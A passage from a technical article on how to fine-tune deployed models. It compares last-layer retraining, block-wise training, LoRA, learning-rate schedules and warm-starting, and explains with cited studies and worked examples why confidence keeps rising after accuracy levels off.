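| 4 billion, after the error | 91.5% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| 4 billion, from the question | 88.0% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| 8 billion, after the error | 86.3% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| 8 billion, from the question | 87.5% | 90.2% | 90.6% |

Training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. When Qiu and Agarwal mixed corrections with the comparison method, the results still did not consistently improve on that method alone.

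This pilot was small and left little room for improvement. The models already solved the held-out problems in 86% to 92% of attempts, and each problem was worth four or five percentage points. The errors were therefore mostly occasional slips, not errors that a model repeats with high confidence. The result was probably also weak because the corrected mistakes had no common cause. Twenty-five images with the same marker all contradict one shortcut, but a correction to one algebra problem may have little to do with the mistake in the next.

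### Finding the cause before choosing the examples

Zhang and colleagues knew which marker to test because they had added it, and they stress that their experiments do not provide a way to discover unknown errors. The other image experiments also began with a suspected feature, such as gender or a yellow circle. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that existing remedies need labels for the misleading feature, although people generally don't know in advance what form it will take. It proposes a method that looks for such features in the gradients without these labels.

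Grouping the errors can suggest a cause, but many errors may not belong to any group. Huang and colleagues reported that, for five language models, between 32% and 51% of the cases their program found did not fit into a cluster. Some may be isolated mistakes that no small set of counterexamples would correct together.

A team can start with the groups from its own error review. Suppose reviewers of the skin photographs notice a ruler in many of the benign moles that the model confidently calls malignant. The team can test whether the ruler causes the error by adding one to benign photographs that the model gets right, without changing anything else. If the answers rarely change, the ruler is probably not the cause. If they often become "malignant", the team should count the labelled photographs with rulers.

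If 400 of 5,000 labelled photographs contain a ruler, and 380 of those are malignant and 20 benign, the simple formula gives a confidence of 0.95 in "malignant" from the ruler alone. Labelling another 1,000 random photographs would not change that figure, because it would add about 76 malignant and 4 benign ones with rulers. Photographing 100 more benign moles next to a ruler would lower it to 380/500, or 0.76. The team could also paste rulers into existing photographs of benign moles or crop them out of the malignant ones, which takes less work but may teach the network to recognise the editing. The team should therefore test the result on unedited photographs of benign moles with real rulers, and keep enough of these out of training to make the test meaningful.

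## Choosing which weights to train

Once the team has enough photographs of benign moles next to rulers, it must decide which of the network's weights to train on them. Training more weights lets the network learn more from the new labels, but it also puts more of the existing features at risk. For one image network with 47 classes, *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (Hergenröther and Orvieto, 2025) reports about 48,000 weights in the last layer and 87.6 million in the whole network. Training with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the existing layers, involves about 741,000.

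| Weights trained | What training can change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | How much each existing feature counts | The network may lack a feature it needs |
| One block of layers | The features computed at one depth | The team may pick the wrong block |
| Low-rank adapter | Many layers, each in a few directions | The few directions may not suffice, and old abilities can still suffer |
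| All weights | Everything | Useful features may change for the worse |
| All weights, starting afresh on old and new data | Everything | The team needs the original data |

### Retraining the last layer

Salman and colleagues could not fully remove the effect of their yellow square by retraining the last layer, even with balanced data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports much more success with other shortcuts. One task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combine a bird with a separate background. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the "wrong" background, so networks learn to rely on the background.

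When Kirichenko and colleagues removed even these exceptions, the network got only 38.4% right in its worst group (one combination of bird and background). It scored 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like but gave that information too little weight.

To correct the weighting, they replaced the last layer of a normally trained network with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on held-out examples with equal numbers from every group.

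| Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mentions of gender, religion and so on | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

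The averages fell because Kirichenko and colleagues weighted the groups as in the original training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

The method works only if the network already computes the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The object determined the label, but the digit could also predict it during training. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, logistic regression could still recover the object from the network's features. When it matched in all of them, logistic regression could recover other digits or clothes, but not cars and trucks. The digit was so much easier to learn that the network had not learned enough about the vehicles.

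A team can run the same test in minutes by fitting a logistic regression to the frozen features on part of its balanced data and measuring accuracy on the rest. A poor result doesn't prove that the information is missing from the whole network. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks after fitting the classifier to features selected from all layers.

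Retraining the last layer has limits, even when the network already has useful features. ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture. On images where texture and shape conflict, Kirichenko and colleagues' network classified objects by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas a network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%.

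### How full fine-tuning can distort good features

Training all the weights can create missing features, but it can also damage features that were already right. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this damage feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. It happens when the last layer fits badly at the start, as a newly attached layer does.

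A very small network can show the effect. Suppose it computes one feature from two measurements, f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies the feature by a last-layer weight v. The right output is x₁ + x₂. The original training found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v should be 1. But the team attaches a new last layer with v = 3. In all the team's labelled examples, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

1. The output is 3 instead of 1. With squared error, the gradient on v is 2 × (3 − 1) × b₁ = 4, while the gradient on b₁ is 2 × (3 − 1) × v = 12. The feature was right, yet it gets the larger push.
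2. Since x₂ is always 0, b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1.
3. After many small steps, v is 2.85 and b₁ is 0.35. Their product is 1, so the network fits every labelled example.
4. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is 2.85 instead of 1.

Training only the last layer would have brought v down to 1 and given the right output for both kinds of input. The team could then have trained all the weights without harm because, with no error left, b₁ would have stayed at 1.

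Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks, then tested it on deep networks. They fine-tuned on six datasets and measured accuracy on new examples from the same sources and on ten shifted datasets kept out of training.

| Weights trained | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

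The difference was largest for a network that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. Training all the weights gave 55.5% accuracy, and training only the last layer gave 79.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of CIFAR-10, training all the weights did better, with 92.3% against 82.7%. Feature distortion is therefore mainly a problem for inputs unlike the labelled ones. Stopping training earlier did not solve it. Even when they chose the stopping point using the shifted test data, training all the weights averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training only the last layer.

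They also found that, on one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. The stronger evidence is that fitting the last layer first cut both movements to about 0.001 and raised accuracy.

A deployed model normally keeps its last layer, which already fits the original data, so the problem should be milder than in these experiments. It is just as severe as in the experiments if the team attaches a new last layer, for instance to add a "none of these" class. An old last layer can also fit the new data badly, as when the labels have changed their meaning. In all these cases, fitting the last layer first takes little compute.

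### Matching the layers to the shift

Lee and colleagues, whose results for training whole networks came up earlier, also divided each network into blocks and trained one block at a time with the rest frozen. On each of seven shifts, the best block did better than the whole network, but which block was best depended on what had changed:

- **The input.** For corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, it was the first block.
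- **The features.** For two datasets where the classes stay the same but contain different animals or objects, it was a middle block.
- **The link between features and labels.** For reversed class numbers, and for the bird and hair-colour tasks with balanced data, it was the last layer.

Training only some layers can beat full fine-tuning because each shift changes one stage of the processing. Blur alters edges and textures, which the early layers detect, but the later layers can still recognise a dog once the early ones have adapted. Freezing the later layers keeps a small dataset from changing them needlessly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training the first block beat full fine-tuning by almost three points with 1,000 labels, and the advantage shrank as labels were added.

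Two shifts that arose naturally fit the pattern. These are the results for the tissue images and the satellite images with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer:

| Weights trained | New hospital | Satellite images from Africa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Input layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

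Hospitals differ in lighting and staining, which changes the input, whereas buildings in a new region have different shapes and spacing. Training the wrong weights would have hurt performance considerably in both cases. A second set of tests with the AdamW optimizer showed a similar pattern but smaller gaps.

Trying every block and keeping the one that scores best is unreliable when the held-out set is small. With 100 held-out images and an accuracy near 92%, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the input layer's 3.3-point advantage over full fine-tuning at the new hospital could easily be chance. Knowing what kind of shift has occurred narrows the choice before the team looks at the scores.

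Gradients are a less reliable guide. Lee and colleagues found that training the layers with relatively large gradients beat full fine-tuning but did not beat choosing the layers by hand. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tested a similar rule for repairing a CIFAR-10 network's errors. Pasichnyk divided the network into seven groups of layers and tried retraining every combination of three, 35 in all. The three groups with the largest gradients on misclassified images came 11th, and a random choice would often do as well, although an earlier version of the paper claimed the rule worked. Small gradients were more informative, because retraining the groups with the smallest gradients added up to 20 errors on balance.

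### When a few hundred labels make the model worse

Full fine-tuning can also leave a model less accurate on the data it was meant to learn. *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned all the weights of scientific models on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled examples from the new conditions. Some models had to detect a particular particle decay among the tracks from a collision. Others predicted a material's band gap, an electronic property whose estimated value depends on the method of calculation.

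| Change | Network | No fine-tuning | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More background tracks (accuracy) | EGNN | 87.7% | 84.2% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Many more background tracks (accuracy) | EGNN | 81.0% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| Different decay (accuracy) | EGNN | 70.7% | 74.2% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| Different decay (accuracy) | DGCNN | 69.0% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 66.0% |
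| Slightly different band-gap calculation (error) | EGNN | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Very different band-gap calculation (error) | EGNN | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

When the shift was small, fine-tuning on 100 labels made the model worse, and 1,000 labels brought little or no gain. The old model was still mostly right, so there were more correct predictions to spoil than errors to fix. When the calculation behind the labels had changed a lot, 100 labels cut the error by a third. For the two networks tested on the same new decay, the labels that helped one made the other worse, so it is risky to generalise from one architecture.

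Zou and colleagues suggest that forgetting caused the losses and that training only some layers might prevent them, but they did not test this. They chose the settings using separate validation data from the new conditions, but this careful tuning did not prevent the losses. A team should always include the old model among the candidates it compares.

### Low-rank adapters

Most teams that fine-tune a large model today would consider LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

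new W = W + s × BA

B and A are two narrow matrices and s is a fixed scale. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, W has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have 32,768 weights, about 3% as many as W. B starts at zero, so the model initially gives exactly the same answers as before.

Hergenröther and Orvieto compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and retraining only the last layer on six image models, using a small dataset of textures. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on five of the models, by 1.7 to 3.4 points. Retraining only the last layer did worse than full fine-tuning on all six, by 2.3 to 5.9 points. The result favours adapters, but LoRA had an extra setting to tune, its rank. Four of LoRA's five leads are also exactly 1.70 points, which is odd enough to make repeating the comparison worthwhile.

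Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, tested models on data from other institutions, which is closer to how a deployed model is used. Starting from DINOv2, a general image model, they trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, with between 479 and 2,075 training images. For polyps and breast lesions, training only the constants that each layer adds to its outputs gave most of the available improvement over a frozen model. On all five polyp test sets, LoRA with 2.7% of the weights matched or beat full fine-tuning. The number of weights that needed training depended more on the kind of image than on the method, so a team can't assume that the number from another task will suit its own.

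Adapters are sometimes less accurate than full fine-tuning. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), an adapter that added 5% more weights had an error of 0.0412 on physics simulations with 1,000 labels, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. Under a harder distribution shift, the gap grew with one way of choosing the labelled examples and shrank with another.

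The number of labels an adapter needs also varies. In *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), LoRA was more accurate than retraining the last layer with as few as three images per class, but it quickly memorised the training set unless training included altered copies of the images. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) compared LoRA with a simple linear model for correcting another model's predictions. On a protein task, LoRA was noisier than the linear model with few labels, but with 500 its error was about half as large. On chatbot ratings, neither method helped much at any label count from 100 to 750.

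Training fewer weights does not guarantee better calibration. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model with a rank-16 adapter was less confident on average than the fully fine-tuned one (0.80 against 0.96), but its expected calibration error was larger (14.9 points against 1.8). Among the language tasks in *HypeLoRA* (2026), LoRA was better calibrated on two and full fine-tuning on two others. A team worried about confident errors therefore has to count them for each option.

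### The learning rate

Some apparent differences between these options come from the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on about 29,000 labelled prompts to recognise unsafe requests, with up to 15 random seeds per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points. When they used the same search to tune both rates on one of the models, the gap closed. This is a reason to tune the rate separately for each option.

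Neither option made the models reliable on unfamiliar prompts. The trained models flagged 27% to 66% of harmless but harmful-looking prompts as unsafe, while a larger model given only instructions flagged 2% to 3%.

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that one training step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

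C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The argument has two parts. The effect of a step on any old answer is limited by the learning rate times the size of the gradient, and the size of the gradient is limited by the square root of the loss.

Confident errors have a high loss, so batches with many of them can do the most damage. The dog photograph discussed earlier had a loss of 3.07, compared with 0.07 for a confident correct answer, so the main term of the limit is between six and seven times as large for the error. The limit is too high for extreme errors, because the loss keeps growing while the gradient on each logit never exceeds 1.

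Prashant and colleagues therefore divide the learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss. They tested this schedule on language models, including one with 4 billion parameters that had to learn facts about invented authors:

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 |
| All weights, usual schedule | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
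| All weights, smaller learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 points |
| All weights, rate adjusted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

Simply lowering the learning rate preserved old abilities but prevented much of the new learning. LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning did, so training only a small number of weights does not by itself prevent forgetting. The adjusted rate only partly protected the model's confidence. On a separate test of truthfulness, the Brier score for the confidence the model stated in words worsened by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 points under the usual schedule.

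### Continuing or starting afresh

All the options so far continue from the old weights. If the team also has the original data, it can train a new network on everything. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that this can work better. A network trained on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole collection reached 74.4% accuracy on new images, while one trained on the whole collection from the start reached 78.0%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%, but on photographs of house numbers there was almost no difference. Both halves came from the same source, so a distribution shift can't explain the lower accuracy.

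Ash and Adams noticed that images from the first half, which the network had already fitted, produced much smaller gradients than new ones. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies all the old weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues. In a three-layer network without added constants, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the logits by 0.6³, or 0.216. The dog photograph's logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 1.08, 0.43 and 0.22. The network still answers "cat", but its confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.51. Before shrinking, the correct logit's gradient was about 15 times as large for this error as for an equally confident right answer. After shrinking, it is 1.5 times as large, so training can adjust to old and new examples together. In Ash and Adams' experiments, this closed the gap and took less time than training from scratch.

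Their networks performed far below the best of the time, partly because they were trained without altered copies of the images. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the test with several remedies. Penalties on large weights closed the gap for most small networks but did not help a larger one. Shrinking or resetting weights worked well for the larger network.

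Training from scratch on a small dataset alone makes little sense. When Ash and Adams moved networks from one dataset to another, continuing from the trained weights was often better with few new examples and training from scratch with many, but they could not predict how many examples it would take for training from scratch to become better. Kutlusan and Li's results agree for small datasets: the adapted DINOv2 beat networks trained from scratch on all eight test sets from outside the training source, although it missed small lesions more often. If the labels have changed meaning, as in the digit experiment that swapped 2 and 7, the old examples need new labels before they are reused.

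### A first choice

The table below suggests where to start. Its cutoff of 30 labels per class comes from an earlier comparison cited by Kumar and colleagues, in which full fine-tuning beat last-layer training on all 11 datasets with more labels per class than that. The cutoff is only a rough guide, since full fine-tuning did harm in some of Zou and colleagues' tests with far more labels per class. Whatever the team tries first, it should compare the result with the old model on held-out data.

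| What has changed | Up to about 30 labels per class | More labels |
|---|---|---|
| The look of the input, such as a new scanner or blur | First block | First block, then compare with all weights |
| The kinds of object within each class | Middle or late block, or an adapter | Adapter, then compare with all weights |
| How well a misleading feature predicts the label | Last layer, on balanced data | Last layer on balanced data, then all weights if the right features are missing |
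| The meaning of the labels | Last layer | Last layer first, then all weights |
| Very little, and the model is still accurate | Keep the old weights | Adapter, or all weights with a rate adjusted to the loss |
| Several things at once, or unknown | Last layer, then an adapter | Last layer first, then all weights |
| Any of these, with the original data available | Continue from the old weights | Compare shrink and perturb with starting afresh |

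## Deciding when to stop: confidence can keep rising after accuracy has levelled off

A team must also decide how long to train. Training on a small dataset usually involves many full passes through the examples, called epochs. In later epochs the network may already classify every labelled example correctly, but the cross-entropy loss is still above zero, so the weights keep changing. From then on, the loss falls mainly because the network becomes more confident, and it can also become more confident in the errors it still makes on new inputs.

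### How a network lowers its loss once every label is right

Take a problem with two classes, and let the margin be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The simplest way to increase the margins is to enlarge the weights of the last layer. Doubling them all doubles every logit, with this effect on a training example that the network gets right and a held-out example that it gets wrong:

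| Example | Margin | Confidence in the answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the training data | 2 → 4 | 0.88 → 0.98 | 0.127 → 0.018 |
| Error in the held-out data | −2 → −4 | 0.88 → 0.98 | 2.13 → 4.02 |

No answer has changed, so accuracy is the same. But the model's confidence in the held-out mistake has risen past the threshold of 0.9, so the mistake now counts as a confident error.

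The gradient on a fitted example is small, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. These small gradients add up because larger logits reduce the loss on all the fitted examples at once. Growth slows as the margin increases. In a model with one feature and a learning rate of 1, the margin takes about 50 steps to go from 2 to 4 and about 350 more to reach 6. It slows less with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. So a gradient too weak to teach a network to combine two facts can still be strong enough to inflate its confidence.

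Higher confidence sometimes lowers the loss on held-out data. Suppose that all held-out answers have a confidence of 0.88 and a fraction e of them are wrong. Doubling the logits changes the average loss from 0.127 + 2e to 0.018 + 4e, which is an improvement only if fewer than about 5% of the answers are wrong. The loss on new inputs is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, which for an accuracy of 90% means a logit margin of about 2.2. On the training data, where every answer is right, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the margin past the value that is best for new inputs.

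*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports the same pattern for networks in general. They are often very well calibrated on their training data throughout training, and their calibration on new data is worse by no more than the usual gap between training and test performance. The paper also notes that if a large network were trained with cross-entropy forever, its ECE on test data would converge to its error rate, because every confidence would approach 1. For example, a network that fitted all 5,000 labelled images of down-sampled ImageNet and got 45% of new ones right would approach an ECE of 55 points. No real training run reaches this limit, but fine-tuning that leaves accuracy unchanged, as in Li and colleagues' three failures, can still make a model more confident in its errors.

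### The pattern in image classifiers

This account of overconfidence goes back to Guo and colleagues, who trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. After they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, test loss began to rise while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They also found that strengthening weight decay, which counteracts logit growth, kept improving calibration well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy.

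In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and lowered the learning rate after epoch 150. From then on, the average test loss rose. Misclassified images accounted for all of the increase, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in both its right and its wrong answers, as in the two-class example.

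More recent models show the same pattern, including when they start from pre-trained weights. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on school science questions. In all three cases, expected calibration error (ECE) on validation data reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For the CIFAR-10 network, ECE was lowest at epoch 60 and higher at both epoch 40 and epoch 200, so stopping too early can also leave a model poorly calibrated.

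Xie and colleagues then divided CIFAR-10 images into those the network classified with high confidence at epoch 60 and those it classified with low confidence. With further training, average confidence on the low-confidence group rose until it nearly matched that on the high-confidence group. Confidence would then be much less useful for deciding which answers to check than it was at epoch 60.

### Facts that a language model already knows

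A pre-trained language model can answer many of the fine-tuning questions before training starts. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects calibration. They sorted questions from a science dataset by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on six mixtures of equal size, ranging from only unknown questions to only known ones.

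On known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. The model's average confidence eventually exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. On new questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and the model was clearly less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Calibration was already worse when only one question in five was known.

A simple explanation is logit growth. The model soon fits the known questions, and further training on them can do little except increase its confidence. New questions take longer to learn, so the model still has wrong answers to correct for more of the training.

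Operational data usually contain many known examples, because a deployed model gets most of its inputs right unless the shift is severe. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on another. They also cite earlier work in which training only on new facts led models to make up answers. Known examples also help to prevent forgetting.

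Wang and colleagues had more success when they kept the known examples but limited how confident the model could become on them. An example counts as known if its loss is below a threshold, which is updated as the model learns. Their method adds a penalty on high confidence for those examples and uses ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. On seven tasks, this reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by 57% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On the science questions, one version of the method lowered ECE from 11.2 to 2.5 points, with accuracy at 85.6% instead of 84.8%. The benefit was smaller but still clear under a distribution shift, when the same models were tested on psychology questions and ECE was 14.8 points instead of 23.4.

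### When fine-tuning makes calibration better

Other studies of language models reach very different conclusions about fine-tuning. The table shows three of them, with ECE in percentage points.

| Study | Starting model | Further training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six base models (average) | The developers' instruction tuning | 68.1% → 71.8% | 6.2 → 19.3 |
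| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Supervised, 500 examples | 80.5% → 81.3% | 16.8 → 6.0 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning, 500 examples | 80.5% → 83.8% | 16.8 → 14.8 |
| Schwager and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B | Supervised, one pass over 57,185 cases | 53.6% → 75.8% | 20.0 → 0.6 |

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, the instruction-tuned versions were 3.7 points more accurate, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher. The increase in ECE was 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 32 points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Presenting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points on average.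 Instruction tuning also increases overconfidence in languages that its training data probably did not include, according to *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026).

Developers often combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that supervised fine-tuning is to blame. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the two methods in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 commonsense questions, and separately on 500 prompts to be judged safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning was about 3 points more accurate on average, but supervised fine-tuning gave a much lower ECE for all three models on every dataset, including two not used in training.

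The two methods reward confidence differently. Suppose that answer A is right for 70% of the questions of some kind and B for the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that picks A with probability p earns on average

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. Nothing in this reward discourages certainty on a question that the model often gets wrong.

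Yaldiz and colleagues point to another cause. Their reinforcement-learning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final answer mostly repeats the conclusion already written, so its probability is close to 1 whether the reasoning is right or wrong. The supervised models learned only from correct answers, without examples of reasoning, so some of their better calibration may come from the different answer format rather than the loss.

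Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, got the best calibration in the table. They predicted whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given the reader's earlier reactions. None of the readers in the 13,759 test cases appeared in the training data. Fine-tuning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence from 0.72 to 0.66 on wrong answers and raised it from 0.75 to 0.78 on right ones.

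Most of the improvement in ECE came from better accuracy rather than lower confidence. The figures for right and wrong answers imply that average confidence over all the test cases rose slightly, from about 0.74 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 54% to 76%, close to the average confidence. Fine-tuning clearly succeeded here, but the model started out little better than guessing. A deployed classifier that already gets 90% of its inputs right has much less room to improve in this way.

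### A survey with no consistent direction

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers more combinations than any of these studies. It fine-tuned six language models for translation, reading questions and mathematics, and computed 12 confidence scores for each model and task, some from token probabilities and others from agreement between repeated answers. Calibration worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations and improved in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of those that worsened and 47 of those that improved.

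In this study, "calibration" means how well a score ranks good answers above bad ones, which is closer to resolution than to ECE. Doubling a two-class model's logits would leave the ranking unchanged, so we can't tell from these counts whether the logits grew. A change in ranking may do more lasting harm than logit growth, because temperature scaling would not undo it.

The almost even split may also be weak evidence that improvement and harm are equally common. For all 18 combinations of model and task, the changes for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for one model's translations. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so its sign has to be reversed before it measures confidence. The two scores should then change in the same direction, because they carry much the same information. The opposite signs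 suggest that the study did not reverse the entropy-based scores before counting. If so, the split partly reflects which scores the study included.

In an example from the study, a model correctly answered before fine-tuning that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a score of 0.70.

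### What decides the outcome

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove a result that helps to explain these differences. A model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that changes the confidence of its top answer, based only on its current value, would lower the expected cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class model is right in 60% of the cases where its confidence is 0.7. Its average loss on them is

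−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

and lowering the confidence to 0.6 would reduce this to 0.673. As long as such an easy gain remains, the model has not minimised its expected loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that ordinary pre-training finds gains of this kind whenever they are easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but they do not prove it.

The theorem concerns the expected loss over all inputs of a certain kind, whereas fine-tuning minimises the loss on the labelled examples. In a single pass through the data the two are nearly the same, because each example is new to the model. If the logits have grown too large, the next few examples will include confident errors, whose large gradients push the confidence back down. On later passes the model may have memorised the labels, and then it no longer makes errors on these examples that would correct its overconfidence.

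This fits Schwager and colleagues' success, because their model saw its training data in one pass, and readers' reactions are so hard to predict that it kept making errors, which limited its confidence. It also fits a remark in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) that models trained in a single pass over large datasets are often well calibrated, while overconfidence is still common after several passes, which is how most fine-tuning works.

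The effect of training on calibration also depends on the starting model. In the table above, ECE rose where it had been low and fell where it had been high. Qwen3-8B gave nearly all its answers a confidence close to 1 before Yaldiz and colleagues trained it, so almost any training that lowered its confidence would have helped. A base model with an ECE of 6 points has less room to improve and more room to get worse. The same supervised method could therefore improve calibration in an overconfident chat model and harm it in a well-calibrated base model.

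Studies disagree on whether supervised fine-tuning alone harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between answers, a stage that does not use cross-entropy on correct answers. But Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested Olmo2 after each training stage and found that every stage after pre-training, including the supervised one, harmed calibration. The two studies measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share with the most common meaning, while Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the words in a single answer. A model that learned to phrase its answers in one standard way would look more confident by Tan and colleagues' measure, even if its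 confidence in the facts had not changed.

A team can judge whether more training is likely to raise confidence without improving accuracy by comparing accuracy on its training and held-out data after every pass. If accuracy is 83% on both, cross-entropy does little to push the model's average confidence much above 83%. If training accuracy reaches 100% while held-out accuracy stays at 83%, further training will probably raise confidence without correcting more errors. The held-out data needs to come from where the model is used.

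### Choosing the stopping point

The standard rule, early stopping, is to keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out data. Berta and colleagues split this loss into a calibration error, which adjusting the model's confidence could remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. Refinement error is low when the model separates the classes well. In their experiments, and in a simplified case they analysed mathematically, the two errors reached their minimums at different points, so the version with the lowest total loss was a compromise that minimised neither.

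An invented two-class example shows how much the choice of stopping rule can matter. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model is equally confident in all its answers on the held-out examples after any given pass.

| After pass | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Loss | Loss after correcting the confidence | Errors above 0.9, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.78 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0 |
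| 6 | 82% | 0.88 | 6 points | 0.486 | 0.471 | 0 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.98 | 15 points | 0.682 | 0.456 | 17 |

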